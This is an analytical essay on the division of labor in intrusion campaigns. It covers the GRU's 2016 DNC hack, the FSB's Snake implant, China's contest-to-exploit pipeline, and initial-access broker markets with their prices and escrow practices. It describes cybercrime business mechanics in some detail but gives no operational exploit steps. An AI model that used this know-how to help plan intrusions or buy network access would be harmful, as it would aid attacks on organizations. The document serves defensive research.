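# Division of labor in state hacking units and the cybercrime economy, and whether AI agents could do every job

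## The jobs in an intrusion campaign and why they are divided

An intrusion campaign is a sustained effort to enter and stay in one or more organizations' networks for intelligence, money or sabotage. Criminal groups run such campaigns, and so do state hacking units, which are military, intelligence or contracted groups that carry out intrusions for a government. The work ranges from writing software to reading stolen mail and paying server bills. Few people can do all of it well, so specialists usually divide it, some working for the same employer and others selling their part to strangers. How they divide it affects how many people a campaign needs, where it tends to go wrong, and whether AI agents (language models that use tools in a loop, acting, reading the result and acting again) could do the work instead.

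### One campaign, from target to delivery

A detailed public example is *United States of America v. Viktor Borisovich Netyksho* (2018), in which a District of Columbia grand jury indicted twelve officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Most of the indictment concerns the 2016 break-ins at the Democratic National Committee (DNC), which runs the Democratic Party, and the Democratic Congressional Campaign Committee (DCCC), which works to elect the party's candidates to the House of Representatives. The allegations are not court findings, but they include names, ranks, dates and, in places, clock times.

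Unit 26165, under Viktor Netyksho, was mainly responsible for the hacking. Unit 74455, under Colonel Aleksandr Osadchuk, helped publish the stolen documents. Within Unit 26165, Major Boris Antonov's department sent targets spearphishing emails, which appear to come from a trusted sender but are meant to steal a password or plant malicious software (malware). Lieutenant Colonel Sergey Morgachev's department built and managed malware. Special counsel Robert Mueller described the same split into specialties in his report, but he cited the indictment for much of his account, so the two sources are not fully independent.

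The campaign started with research. On March 15, 2016, Ivan Yermakov, an officer in Antonov's department, looked up the devices connected to the DNC's network and read public material about the party and Hillary Clinton. Mueller noted that the GRU studied its targets before it had any passwords for their networks, and concluded that it had picked them deliberately.

The next job was getting in. Senior Lieutenant Aleksey Lukashev, also of Antonov's department, sent a fake security notice to the chairman of Clinton's campaign on March 19. Two days later he and his colleagues had the account's contents, over 50,000 emails. On April 6 the officers emailed a DCCC employee, who typed in her password, and on April 12 they used it to enter the DCCC's network. Criminals can buy this step from an initial-access broker, a specialist who gains access to networks and sells it to others. A hand-off is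 the point where one specialist's output passes to the next, as when a stolen password reaches the person who will use it. In the DCCC case, the hand-off took at most six days.

The software came from developers, who write or maintain exploits, malware or the tools operators use. Nikolay Kozachek developed and customized X-Agent, a program that records keystrokes and captures screens, and Pavel Yershov helped test it before use. The grand jury named nobody as a writer of exploits, which are code or techniques that turn a software flaw into unauthorized access or control. The hackers used stolen passwords to get into both party networks.

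An operator is the person, or AI agent, who issues commands inside a victim's network. Kozachek and Second Lieutenant Artem Malyshev did part of this job through a control panel on a leased server in Arizona. On April 14 the officers monitored one DCCC employee's screen and typing over eight hours. On April 18 they used a DCCC employee's credentials to enter the DNC's network, and by June they had gained access to about 33 computers there.

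All of this ran through rented machines. An infrastructure manager obtains, configures and replaces the servers and relays that a campaign uses. Aleksey Potemkin supervised staff in a Unit 74455 department that did this work. The grand jury tied the department's machines to the release of documents and to social media accounts, but did not claim that he ran the servers behind the break-ins. Kozachek and Yershov, the malware developers, set up and tested the relay between X-Agent and its control panel on April 19.

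An intelligence service also needs an analyst to decide what is worth taking, read it, and turn it into something a superior can use. The indictment doesn't attribute this job to any officer, though on April 15 the officers searched a DCCC computer for politicians' names and copied selected folders. In this campaign, delivering the material meant publishing it. On June 14 the DNC announced that Russian government hackers had broken in. The next day, between 4:19 and 4:56 p.m. Moscow time, officers logged into a Unit 74455 server and searched for a handful of English phrases. At 7:02 p.m. "Guccifer 2.0", supposedly a lone Romanian hacker, published a first blog post containing several of them. On July 22, three days before the Democratic convention, WikiLeaks released more than 20,000 of the stolen emails and other documents.

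A launderer is a person or network that turns stolen or extorted funds into money that can be spent. The GRU officers instead needed to spend money they already had without showing where it came from. The grand jury charged eleven of the twelve with conspiring to launder the equivalent of more than $95,000, mainly in bitcoin, to pay for servers, domains and accounts. It did not single out any officer as the launderer.

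Six of the twelve held command or supervisory posts, which probably reflects whom prosecutors could identify and wanted to name more than the real ratio of managers to staff. The jobs overlapped. Malyshev monitored the malware and also upgraded the control panel's software. Yermakov researched targets, helped steal email, and read up on the security company that the victims had hired. In a separate part of the case, Anatoliy Kovalev of Unit 74455 and unnamed colleagues studied election websites, broke into one state's election board, took data on about 500,000 voters, and later sent phishing emails to Florida officials. It is unclear from the document whether the colleagues divided those tasks among themselves or Kovalev was a generalist.

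A ransomware campaign has similar middle stages but ends differently. The intruder copies confidential files, encrypts the victim's machines, and demands payment for the decryption key and for keeping the files private. The intruder is often a ransomware affiliate, who uses a ransomware group's software and shares the ransom with the group. *The Malware as a Service ecosystem* (Patsakis, Arroyo and Casino, 2024) lists other roles, including negotiators, recruiters, accountants, money launderers, and a small administration team that chooses victims and allocates the money.

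### Why people specialize

Adam Smith opened *The Wealth of Nations* (1776) by illustrating the division of labor with a pin workshop. A worker who repeats one step gets quicker at it, wastes no time moving between steps, and is more likely to think of a tool that shortens the work. Jonathan Lusthaus, an Oxford sociologist, heard much the same about cybercrime in almost 250 interviews with police, security professionals and former offenders. His *How Does the Business of Cybercrime Work?* reports that few offenders are good at every part of the business, and that they earn more by investing in one trade and relying on others for the rest. Even malware production can be divided among a project lead, programmers with different expertise, and a salesman.

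Smith thought that the size of the market limits how far labor can be divided. The economists Becker and Murphy argued in *The Division of Labor, Coordination Costs, and Knowledge* (1992) that coordination costs usually limit it sooner. These costs are the time, money and errors caused by getting separate workers to act together.

Their model assumes identical workers and a product that requires every task, so the task done worst limits total output. Intrusions fit that assumption fairly well, because a stolen password is worth little to a group with nobody who can work inside the network. A team of *n* people divides the tasks evenly. Each person splits their time between learning tasks and doing them, so someone with fewer tasks can learn each one better. Output per worker before costs, B(n), therefore rises with the number of specialists. In Becker and Murphy's worked example, it grows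 in proportion to *n* raised to a power θ, where θ measures how strongly time spent learning a task improves performance on it.

The coordination cost per worker, C(n), rises with *n* too. People shirk more when their share of the proceeds is smaller. Anyone who controls an essential part can hold up the others for a bigger cut, and messages go astray. Net output per worker is

B(n) − C(n),

and the best *n* is where the marginal gain equals the marginal cost, B′(n) = C′(n). At that point one more specialist adds exactly as much through sharper skills as through extra trouble.

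Some invented numbers make this concrete. Let B(n) = 100√n and C(n) = 25(n − 1), in arbitrary units of output per worker.

| Specialists, n | Gain, B(n) | Coordination cost, C(n) | Net output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| 2 | 141 | 25 | 116 |
| 4 | 200 | 75 | 125 |
| 6 | 245 | 125 | 120 |
| 9 | 300 | 200 | 100 |

The marginal gain is 50/√n and the marginal cost is 25, so the best team size is n = 4. Members of a nine-person team are far more skilled than a person working alone, yet each nets no more. If each extra colleague cost 12.5 instead of 25, the best team would have 16 members. The best size depends just as much on the gain from practice. With θ at zero, B(n) is flat, so any coordination cost makes the best size one. This case is relevant to AI agents already trained in every task.

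Becker and Murphy also assumed that general knowledge raises the return to specializing, which implies that work is divided more finely as a field's technology advances. Their assumption that real teams are efficient, which they defended as a good approximation in competitive markets, fits state units less well. No rivals bid for a GRU department's work, so its structure may depend as much on rank and budgets as on B(n) and C(n).

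### Hiring and buying

Specialists can work together as employees of one organization, whose rules and managers coordinate them, or as separate businesses that buy from and sell to one another. Becker and Murphy counted both arrangements as teams, and expected specialists to work as separate businesses wherever the market could coordinate them at lower cost than a single organization.

The GRU hired staff for the core of its campaign. In October 2018 American prosecutors brought a second case, over the hacking of anti-doping agencies and other sports bodies, and the U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Charges Russian GRU Officers* again lists Yermakov, Malyshev and Antonov's deputy, Dmitriy Badin. Keeping trained people on the payroll makes them available for the next target. The GRU also bought services from outsiders. It leased servers from commercial hosts around the world and used outside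 currency exchangers to help move its bitcoin. Making payments took coordination even inside the organization. One email account that the officers kept for this purpose received hundreds of payment requests, some specifying the amount to a millionth of a bitcoin, from about 100 other accounts.

In *Plug and Prey*, van Wegberg, Tajalizadehkhoob and colleagues (2018) used transaction cost economics, the theory of when a firm makes a component and when it buys one, to work out which parts are suited to buying. A part suits an open, anonymous market when one seller's version will do as well as another's. If the part has to fit a single buyer's job, each side could lose if the other backs out. Trade then moves to invitation-only circles or to deals with special safeguards, or the buyer does the work in-house.

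Their data from eight anonymous markets between 2011 and 2017 partly support this. Sellers offered something for most stages of a cybercrime, but usually only a niche product. The researchers used buyer feedback as a proxy for sales. "Cash-out" goods, mostly stolen card details but also guides and currency exchange, received 236,566 pieces of feedback, compared with 2,446 for malware and 1,335 for exploits. By a conservative estimate, sales of goods meant for use in further crime totaled only a little over $8 million across the whole period. Van Wegberg and colleagues took the lack of strong growth to mean that criminals still found critical parts hard to outsource.

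Buying has drawbacks besides the price. A malware author may belong to the group or sell to it from outside, and the main differences, according to Patsakis and colleagues, are access to the source code and the support that comes with it. A group without the code depends on its supplier for repairs. Buyers also can't sue a seller who cheats them. Criminal markets instead use ratings and reviews, escrow (a third party holds the payment until the goods prove to be as promised), and arbitration by a senior member who can have the loser banned. Lusthaus compared these mechanisms to those of legitimate commerce. In the model, they lower C(n), and they allow people who will never meet to specialize.

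### What each kind of evidence can show

Leaked internal messages, such as those of the ransomware group Conti, reveal pay, quarrels and chains of command, but they cover one group over one period. Such leaks are also scarce. *The Gozi group* (Lusthaus, van Oss and Amann, 2023) notes that data on criminal forums are abundant, while there is less work on how the groups themselves operate. Indictments attach jobs to names and dates, but prosecutors select what helps to prove a crime and can keep their methods secret. *How They Do It GRU Hackers Versus US Elections*, a press analysis reposted by Packet Storm, notes that the GRU indictment does not reveal the source of its attribution. Defendants also seldom get to contest the prosecutors' account. *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* (Eckel) describes arrests of Russian hackers abroad as relatively rare, although *U.S. Extradites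 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (The Moscow Times, 2026) shows that some do reach American courts. Timestamps record when a person or program acted, and enough of them can suggest office hours and days off. They do not show how many people shared a keyboard, and intruders can forge them. Market data supply prices and volumes but miss salaried work, private deals and anything criminals buy in the open. The last omission may be large, because much of the work, such as building a website or translating a text, looks legal. *Entanglement* (Paquet-Clouston, García and colleagues, 2022) matched at least 7.2% of users on one public internet-marketing forum to accounts on cybercrime forums. One person had ordered text on the marketing forum for websites that spread banking malware.

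## Developers of exploits and malware

Developers do most of their work before an intrusion begins and after someone discovers it. In between, they may never access the victim's network unless they also work as operators, as Kozachek did with the GRU's X-Agent.

### From a flaw to a working tool

The work starts with researchers looking for mistakes in widely used products, such as phones, browsers and mail servers, that would let an outsider do something the manufacturer never intended. The most useful find is a zero-day, a flaw that neither the manufacturer nor the public knows about, so no fix exists. Intelligence agencies and military hackers normally spend thousands of hours looking for zero-days, according to Temple-Raston (2024). The skill is also specialized. Chinese teams used to attack phones at Pwn2Own, an international contest in which researchers break into real products for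 prizes, but they stopped coming in 2018. Benincasa (2024), in *From Vegas to Chengdu*, a study for the university ETH Zurich, reported that nobody at the contest attempted an iPhone or a Google Pixel in 2022 or 2023. He thought the loss of those specialists explained this far better than the phones having become unbreakable.

A researcher who finds a flaw may at first only be able to crash a program. Somebody then has to turn the crash into control of the program and make the exploit work reliably on the device models and software versions that targets own, because a failed attempt can alert the victim. Phones and browsers have several layers of protection, so developers often need an exploit chain, a series of exploits that each get past one layer. Contest teams have to both find the flaws and develop the exploits. At China's Tianfu Cup in 2021, the Pangu Team took over an iPhone 13 Pro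 after a single click on a link.

An exploit gets the intruder in, but usually does little else. The intruder then installs an implant, which is malware that stays on the machine, carries out commands and sends back data. The implant's developer works much like any other software engineer, except that the users may be poor programmers. *Supply Chain Analysis*, a 2013 report by Moran and Bennett for the security company FireEye, describes a typical hand-off in which a skilled developer writes a builder, a program with menus that operators use to choose settings and produce a new variant of the malware. The operators can then be better at intrusion than at programming, which Moran and Bennett thought allowed a faster pace of attacks.

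Before release, somebody has to check that the implant works and that common security products don't flag it. The GRU and the ransomware group Conti both had their own people for this. A good result lasts only until security companies next update their products, so testers have to keep repeating the work.

Once defenders find an implant on one network, they can publish its distinguishing features so that everyone else can search for it. The developers then have to rewrite the implant or give it up. Routine changes also create work for developers. Moran and Bennett examined a builder for a family of malware called 9002. Its developer had hard-coded the exact position of the operator's settings within the malware file. Changing the malware could move those settings, and the developer then had to correct the builder too. In the copy they recovered, the builder's timestamp was a little under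 three hours later than that of the malware it produced. From late October 2012, attackers gradually switched to a design that stored the settings separately, so the developer no longer had to make these corrections.

This upkeep is what makes development a standing job. Suppose that a tool takes F months of labor to build and m months of labor a year to maintain, and that k campaigns share it for T years. The labor per campaign is

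(F + mT) / k.

As a hypothetical example, a programmer might spend a year writing an implant and then ten more maintaining it full-time (F = 12, m = 12, T = 10). That is 132 months of work, 120 of them maintenance. If eleven campaigns share the implant, the work comes to 12 months per campaign instead of 132 for a single one. A group with only one target may therefore do better with a disposable implant that takes little work, while a group that expects to spy for decades has reason to keep developers on staff.

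### Snake

The FSB, Russia's main security service, maintained an implant called Snake for almost twenty years. Most of what is public about it comes from *Hunting Russian Intelligence “Snake” Malware* (2023), an advisory that the U.S. Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) issued with American and allied partners. FBI agent Forry swore to much the same facts, in places word for word, in *Affidavit in Support of an Application Under Rule 41 for a Warrant* (2023), so the two documents are one government account rather than independent confirmation of each other.

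The unit responsible, which security companies often call Turla, belongs to Center 16, the part of the FSB that collects signals intelligence. It began writing the Snake implant, first named Uroburos, in late 2003. It seems to have finished the first versions within months, around early 2004, and started using them soon afterwards. The unit upgraded and redeveloped Snake almost constantly until 2023.

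The main developers were FSB officers in Ryazan, a city southeast of Moscow, and some versions of the code contained their nicknames. Officers in Ryazan also used the tool daily in operations around the world, and other operators ran it from a Center 16 building in Moscow. Investigators could tell the Ryazan operations from those launched elsewhere by their infrastructure and techniques.

The developers designed Snake so that they could replace one part without changing the rest. For example, they could switch to another method of communication if they believed that defenders had discovered the current one. Versions for Windows, macOS and Linux worked together, and Snake had surprisingly few bugs for such complex software. After security companies published reports on it, the developers added new ways of avoiding detection. In 2014, they also changed a signature phrase in the code to a ruder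 one. Their private jokes and taunts later helped American investigators attribute the implant to the FSB. Snake's code became the basis for at least one other tool, Carbon.

Turla installed Snake sparingly, to reduce the chance of discovery. Even so, over the years Turla used it to steal documents from hundreds of computers in at least 50 countries, according to the Justice Department. Many other infected machines served only as relays. Between about 2015 and 2017, the FBI watched operators try to copy what they believed were internal United Nations and NATO documents from the foreign ministry of a NATO member. Operators also did some of the maintenance, reinfecting machines within days if they stopped responding.

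Some FSB operators used Snake to its full potential, while others seemed unfamiliar with its more advanced functions. CISA took this to illustrate how difficult it is to use such an advanced toolset across teams in different places. One would also expect this difference when developers and operators are separate people, since developers who run their own software already know what it can do and see its faults firsthand. But neither CISA nor Forry placed the weaker operators in Moscow or identified the stronger ones as the developers. The weaker operators may have been new, or their targets may have required only the basic functions. The difference in skill is therefore good evidence that coordination was difficult, but weaker evidence that separating the two jobs caused the difficulty.

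Some of the mistakes occurred close to the hand-off, when operators, apparently rushing deployments, failed to remove function names and developers' comments from Snake's files. This gave investigators a view of its inner workings. The developers themselves chose an encryption key too short to be secure. Keeping developers close to operations evidently did not prevent either kind of mistake. CISA said such errors gave investigators a foothold. The FBI learned to decrypt Snake's traffic and wrote a program, PERSEUS, that commanded Snake to overwrite its own vital components. On May 9, 2023, the Justice Department announced that it had used PERSEUS to disable the implant on compromised computers.

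### Toolmakers who supply several groups

The developers in Ryazan supplied colleagues in their own unit. Moran and Bennett thought they had found a developer or team of developers supplying groups that otherwise worked separately. They examined eleven campaigns that appeared unrelated and targeted 15 industries between July 2011 and September 2013. They found the same tools, pieces of code and digital certificates, which are meant to identify a program's origin, in 110 malware files from these campaigns. More than half the files contained one of two versions of a small component, and the versions differed only in indentation. Six of the campaigns used a total of 28 files with the same build time, 20:25 on December 19, 2012.

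Moran and Bennett had high confidence that a "digital quartermaster" supplied and maintained malware for separate groups, medium confidence that the groups shared tools informally, and low confidence that one large group had run all eleven campaigns. Passwords and campaign labels were generally consistent within a campaign but differed between campaigns, which counted against the single-group explanation. These ratings cannot be read as probabilities, because if a common supplier is very likely, an explanation without one can't also be moderately likely. In an interview that Vulners reposted, Moran compared the arrangement to an armory that issues rifles to infantry. He said the tool was not for sale in the criminal underworld, so somebody must have held it privately.

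Moran and Bennett found many of the files by searching for the shared components and certificates, so the campaigns they found were bound to have something in common, which limits what the study can prove. They acknowledged that they didn't know how common such suppliers were. Some of the overlaps are also weaker evidence than others, because unrelated malware carried the same certificates.

They did not discuss the possibility that developers take code with them when they change jobs. Each explanation should leave different traces. A common supplier can send the same update to several groups at about the same time, year after year. A developer who moves brings the code as it was on the day they left, and the two versions then diverge. Someone who copies from a captured sample usually gets an older version and may struggle to alter it. The 28 files suggest that several groups received output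 from the same build, which fits a supplier better than a change of job. Informal sharing would also fit, if one group passed the file or its builder to the others. Attackers can forge build times, though it is hard to see why six campaigns would all choose the same false minute.

A leak from Knownsec, a Chinese security company, gives a more direct example of a supplier with several customers. DomainTools' *The Knownsec Leak* describes products for attacking browsers, taking over email accounts and mapping internal networks. The main clients were police bureaus, defense research institutes and probably the Ministry of State Security (MSS), China's main civilian intelligence agency. Product brochures can exaggerate, and a client list doesn't show which customer used which tool in an intrusion.

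Sharing tools saves labor but makes exposure more likely. Suppose defenders have a 10% chance each year of catching a tool in any one campaign. A tool used in only one campaign has a 90% chance of staying secret for the year. If it is used in eleven and the chances are independent, the probability falls to 0.9¹¹, or about 31%. One discovery can also lead defenders to the other campaigns, much as Moran and Bennett worked outward from the first campaign they spotted. But sharing also makes attackers harder to identify, because the tool no longer points to a single group. Sekoia's *A three-beat waltz*, a study of Chinese state hacking, emphasizes how difficult it is to trace campaigns to particular state units.

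### How China's contests and security firms supply flaws

A state can also get flaws from people it doesn't employ. China has a large pool of such people, partly because of its early amateur hackers. ETH Zurich studied 40 influential figures from that scene, according to a commentary published by RUSI, a British defense think tank. Many of them founded security start-ups or helped build security teams at companies such as Tencent and Huawei. Cary and Benincasa analyzed more than 120 hacking contests held in China since 2004. Many use artificial puzzles and serve mainly for training and recruitment. A few, above all the Tianfu Cup, require teams to break into real products with new exploits.

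In 2018 the government stopped Chinese researchers from competing abroad. The Tianfu Cup, which admits only Chinese teams, began in Chengdu that November. In July 2021 three government bodies published rules on software flaws, which took effect in September (Cary and Del Rosso, 2023, *Sleight of hand*). Benincasa says the rules oblige companies and their researchers to give the government any zero-day within two days of finding it. In December 2021 the industry ministry suspended an information-sharing arrangement with Alibaba Cloud after one of the company's engineers reported a flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to the organization that maintains it without telling the authorities first.

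Recorded Future's *China’s Zero-Day Pipeline* adds that the rules prohibit disclosure to foreign entities. Researchers have nevertheless continued to inform foreign manufacturers. Benincasa counted an average of 18 reports a month from China to Microsoft between 2017 and 2020, and 22 a month between 2021 and 2023. Reports to Apple also rose, from 6 a month to 11, although his Apple data end in January 2022.

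The MSS separately runs a national database of flaws and ranks partner companies by how many they submit. Benincasa, drawing on Cary and Del Rosso, reports that 151 partners supplied at least 1,955 flaws, at least 141 of them critical. More than half of the top-ranked partners also help organize or sponsor hacking contests. The commission that advises the U.S. Congress on China had already concluded in *China's Cyber Capabilities* (2022) that the MSS exploits flaws submitted to the government and often has contractors carry out the intrusions.

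Evidence for the hand-off to contractors comes from i-SOON, a company that broke into foreign networks for Chinese government clients and whose internal files appeared online in February 2024. In one chat, its staff discussed whether they could get exploits from the 2021 Tianfu Cup. They wrote that "the Ministry" passed these to Jiangsu province every year, and guessed that only strong provinces received them. Benincasa suspects "the Ministry" meant the MSS, whose officers often use the police ministry as cover. On his reading, a central agency collects the exploits, provincial offices receive them, and contractors' operators use them.

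The chat is secondhand talk from a firm that wanted the exploits, but the timing of two attacks is consistent with it. At the first Tianfu Cup, Zhao Qixun broke into an iPhone with an exploit chain known as Chaos. Hackers began using it against Uyghurs shortly afterwards and continued until Apple released a fix in January 2019. In 2021, attackers exploited a flaw in Microsoft Exchange, an email server, three days after a team had demonstrated it at the contest. Someone else could have found the same flaw independently, but if the exploit came from the contest, the attackers got it either before the event or within three days of the demonstration. VMware, whose products contestants also broke into that year, said the researchers had reported the flaws to the Chinese government as the law required, but later retracted the statement.

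Researchers and operators in this system are mostly different people. According to Benincasa, the contract hackers identified in leaks and indictments have not competed in the contests, and there is usually no clear evidence tying contest winners to intrusions. Researchers may not know how their work is used. The separation protects researchers' reputations from association with the operations and lets the state use elite researchers without hiring them.

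It also leaves the state dependent on a few individuals. Yuki Chen found 68% of the flaws that 360 Vulcan, a team at the security company Qihoo 360, reported to Microsoft. After Chen moved to a new company, Cyber Kunlun, in 2020, Vulcan's reports fell sharply, and Chen supplied 62% of Cyber Kunlun's. This suggests that skill, at least, moves with staff, as it must if job changes are to explain shared malware. China has also looked for ways to automate the work. CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes government-backed "Robot Hacking Games", in which teams compete to advance software that finds, fixes and exploits flaws automatically.

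How much the state gains from this is uncertain. The same researchers also report many flaws to manufacturers, whose fixes protect anyone who installs them. Yet Benincasa cites figures from the security company Mandiant showing that Chinese state-linked groups had exploited more zero-days than those of any other country, though the figures include only the cases that defenders discovered. Benincasa leaves open whether the groups are using different flaws from the ones researchers report, or benefiting from slow fixes and careless victims.

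Newer contests will make it harder to trace exploits to later attacks. Insurance Journal (2025) reported that Chinese events had added domestic electric cars, phones and computers to their targets, in line with a policy of relying less on foreign technology. The Tianfu Cup returned on January 29 and 30, 2026, after a two-year break. Briefly's *China Revives Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest Under Increased Secrecy* cites the research group Natto Thoughts as saying that the Ministry of Public Security now organizes it. VPN Central's *China Relaunches Tianfu Cup Hacking Contest with Government Control and Secrecy* lists the iPhone 17 and Windows 11 among the targets and reports that no public results followed. Without results, outsiders can no longer match a demonstration to a later attack the way they did with Chaos.

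## Brokers who sell access to networks

Initial-access brokers break into networks and leave the rest of the attack to their customers. They commonly use stolen passwords, phishing and known flaws that the victim has not fixed, so they can work without the zero-days that contest teams find. According to ZeroFox's *The Role of Initial Access Brokers in Ransomware Operations* (2026), brokers save ransomware affiliates much of the research and intrusion work that usually takes weeks. Buyers have included the ransomware groups Conti and Akira.

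### What a broker sells

Most brokers sell a working login to a company's remote-access service, remote control of one of its machines, or a hidden program already running on a server. What a buyer can do depends heavily on the privilege level that comes with this access. An ordinary user account can reach roughly what one employee can, while a domain administrator controls accounts and machines across the whole network. *Initial Access Brokers have Shifted to High-Value Targets and Premium Pricing* (2026), by the security company Rapid7, covers sales threads on five criminal forums from the second half of 2025. Where sellers stated a privilege level, 42.9% offered an ordinary domain account and 32.1% a domain administrator's.

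There is also a high-volume trade in individual people's accounts, at much lower prices. Nurmi, Niemelä and Brumley (2023), in *Malware Finances and Operations*, collected prices from Genesis Market, which sold access to the online accounts of people whose computers were infected with password-stealing malware. The median price was $5, and 91% of prices fell between $1 and $20. Some of the stolen passwords open corporate accounts, and brokers pick these out to obtain the network access they sell.

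A typical advertisement gives the victim's country, industry and annual revenue, the type of access and the privilege level. Some sellers also list the victim's security software. Naming the victim is risky, because a reader could break in without paying or a security company could warn the victim. But ZeroFox finds that sellers often include a name or an email domain. Rapid7 cautions that the revenue figures may be wrong, because brokers get them from their own online searches.

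### Prices

ZeroFox lists the victim's revenue as the main influence on price, since it limits how large a ransom the victim could pay. Access to companies in North America, Western Europe and Australia costs more, as does access with higher privileges or a better chance of staying undiscovered. Hospitals and government bodies draw higher bids, but some buyers refuse them because an attack might attract too much police attention.

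Buyers should also pay more for exclusive access, because a seller can copy a password and sell it again. The evidence for this is better for a related product, software that hides malware from security tools. *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service* (2026), a study of the forum exploit.in, reports that a single manual job could cost a few dollars, while sellers asked $8,000 to $12,000 a month for a version that no other customer would receive.

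ZeroFox gives these typical prices for network access:

| Access | Typical price |
|---|---|
| Remote access to a company, low privilege | $100–2,000 |
| Ordinary domain account | $500–5,000 |
| Administrator of one machine | $1,000–10,000 |
| Domain administrator | about $8,167 on average |
| Large enterprise or critical sector | $50,000–100,000 or more |

Rapid7's newest study found a mean asking price of $113,275 across 530 threads on five forums, up from $2,726 in its study of three forums a year earlier. Most of the increase comes from adding DarkForums, an English-language forum with relatively open registration, where sellers claimed to offer access to very large organizations and asked very high prices. The mean was about $6,400 on RAMP, an invitation-only Russian forum with almost as many threads. If every thread counted equally, the DarkForums mean would have to be around $260,000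 to produce the overall figure.

A few such listings can raise the mean far above most asking prices. For example, nine listings at $2,000 and one at $1 million have a mean of $101,800 and a median of $2,000. Rapid7 did not publish medians, but its study of July to December 2024 gives a better idea of ordinary prices. It found that 39% of offers were between $500 and $1,000, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Exploit Low-Cost Initial Access Broker Market*. Rapid7 also reported that 71.4% of offers came with a stated level of privilege, so buyers usually got more than a bare login.

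The two companies also disagree about the trend. Rapid7 concluded that brokers were moving to larger victims and charging more. ZeroFox found that median prices had fallen for every type of access over three years, and that victims with revenue of at least $100 million fell from 38.1% of listings in 2023 to 30.6% in 2025. The average price of lower-tier access fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to under $500 in early 2026. Rapid7's results for the forums it covered in both years don't show a consistent trend. On Exploit, the average price rose sixfold while the victims' average revenue fell from about $314 million to $58 million. On BreachForums, the price halved while revenue rose slightly. The change in which forums Rapid7 covered probably explains more of the jump in its figures than any change in what brokers do. These are also mostly asking prices, which may be well above what anyone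 paid.

### Bad access and how buyers protect themselves

Access can stop working before a broker sells it, because the victim's staff may change a password, fix the flaw or find the intruder's program. ZeroFox reports that a listing often stays up for days or weeks before anyone buys. If, for example, access had a 3% chance of failing each day, about 65% of it would still work after two weeks and about 40% after thirty days.

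A second intruder can also spoil the access. Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026* (2026) describes a broker who infected a company through a fake copy of a popular program and passed the access to a group that stole customer data and deployed ransomware. While Mandiant was still helping the company recover, the same broker got in again through another fake program and supplied a different group. The security team, already on alert from the first attack, removed the second group within two hours. The broker had not resold the same login in this case, but a buyer faces the same danger when a broker secretly sells one login twice.

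The seller knows much more about the access than the buyer does, as with a used car. Suppose that working access is worth $6,000 to an affiliate, that honest brokers won't take less than $4,000, and that half of the listings are duds. If buyers can't tell which listings are duds, they should pay at most $3,000. The honest brokers then leave, and only duds remain.

Escrow solves part of the problem by letting the buyer log in and check that the privilege level matches the advertisement before the seller gets the money. Buyers then no longer have to offer less in case the login doesn't work. But escrow can't show whether the seller kept a copy of the login or whether the victim will soon notice the intrusion. The forum exploit.in runs its own escrow service and encourages, and sometimes requires, members to use it, according to *Inside Crypter-as-a-Service*. HackForums, an English-language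 forum, relies more on free trials and other members' recommendations.

For those risks, the buyer depends on the seller's reputation. A broker who expects to make forty more sales would lose more from one complaint than they would gain by dishonestly selling the same access twice. This may be one reason a few sellers account for so much of the trade. Two users posted 78.8% of the RAMP threads that Rapid7 analyzed, and Comparitech found one broker with 41 listings in a leaked copy of RAMP's database. A reputation that depends on a forum is also fragile. Police seizures and repeated security breaches drove the better brokers away from BreachForums, and its access threads fell by about 52% after the arrest of Kai West, who had traded there as IntelBroker.

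Some buyers instead offer the broker a share of the profits, typically 20% to 50% according to Mandiant. This shifts risk to the broker, who earns nothing if the access proves useless, may wait weeks for the money, and has to trust the buyer to be honest about the ransom. It also gives the broker good reason not to sell the same access to anyone else.

### From eight hours to 22 seconds

Mandiant measures the time between the first group's earliest activity in a network and the second group's. The median fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds in 2025. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026), the announcement that accompanied the full report, gives the same figures.

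Twenty-two seconds is too short to advertise access, agree on a price and complete an escrow payment, so the two sides must have made their arrangement before the break-in, and software must do the hand-off. In many of the cases, the broker's malware installed the second group's malware directly. Mandiant counts that installation as the second group's first activity, even if none of its members is online at the time.

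The operators can arrive much later. In one 2025 case, a broker that Mandiant calls UNC1543 infected a computer through a compromised website. About 70 minutes later, its malware installed a tool belonging to UNC2165, a ransomware group that overlaps with Evil Corp, which the U.S. Treasury sanctioned in 2019. UNC2165 began exploring the network 45 minutes after that. The 22-second figure is therefore weak evidence of how quickly people work, although such a fast handoff does leave defenders with less time.

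Mandiant describes three ways brokers hand off access to buyers. In the oldest, the broker breaks into a network and then looks for a buyer on a forum, so the access sits idle for a while. In the second, the buyer advertises for access to companies in certain countries or above a certain revenue, or pays a broker to distribute its malware. The third is a standing partnership, whose terms outsiders rarely learn. The buyer then generally takes over less than 30 seconds after the broker gets in. In one such partnership, UNC2165 gets almost all its access from UNC1543, though UNC1543 has other customers.

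The median could have fallen sharply even if none of these arrangements became faster. Suppose 45% of hand-offs are automatic and take 20 seconds, while the rest are forum sales that take ten hours. The median is ten hours. If the automatic share rises to 55%, the median drops to 20 seconds. Mandiant suggests that arrangements led by the buyer may have become more common.

Groups that work together repeatedly avoid most of the effort of dealing with strangers. If a group spends 40 hours finding and vetting a partner, and the two then work on 20 victims together, the search averages two hours per victim. In Becker and Murphy's terms, the coordination cost C(n) falls while the two groups remain separate specialists.

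### Hand-offs between state groups

The word "broker" implies a sale, but some groups pass on access because their government tells them to. In 2025 Talos, the threat research group at the networking company Cisco, proposed calling all groups that pass on access "initial access groups" and classifying them by motive. A group qualifies if it routinely hands access to others, even if it has the skills to run a whole campaign itself.

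Financially motivated groups are the traditional brokers. Talos cites ToyMaker, which broke into critical infrastructure companies and passed access to ransomware groups such as Cactus. In the intrusion Talos investigated, ToyMaker took only credentials and did not look for valuable documents. State-sponsored groups break into networks for other units of the same government. ShroudedSnooper, which Talos links to Iran, has supplied access to a group that destroys data. Opportunistic groups supply both criminals and governments. A contractor might break in for an intelligence agency during working hours and later resell the same access to criminals, which would also confuse investigators. Talos puts UNC5174 in this category because it supplies state espionage groups and its suspected member came from a Chinese hacktivist team.

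Timing helps to tell the categories apart, though not reliably. A criminal broker wants to sell access before it stops working, while a state group can wait until somebody needs access to the target. ShroudedSnooper's partner often started work as soon as the access was ready, but for one victim in Israel, the hand-off came more than a year after the break-in.

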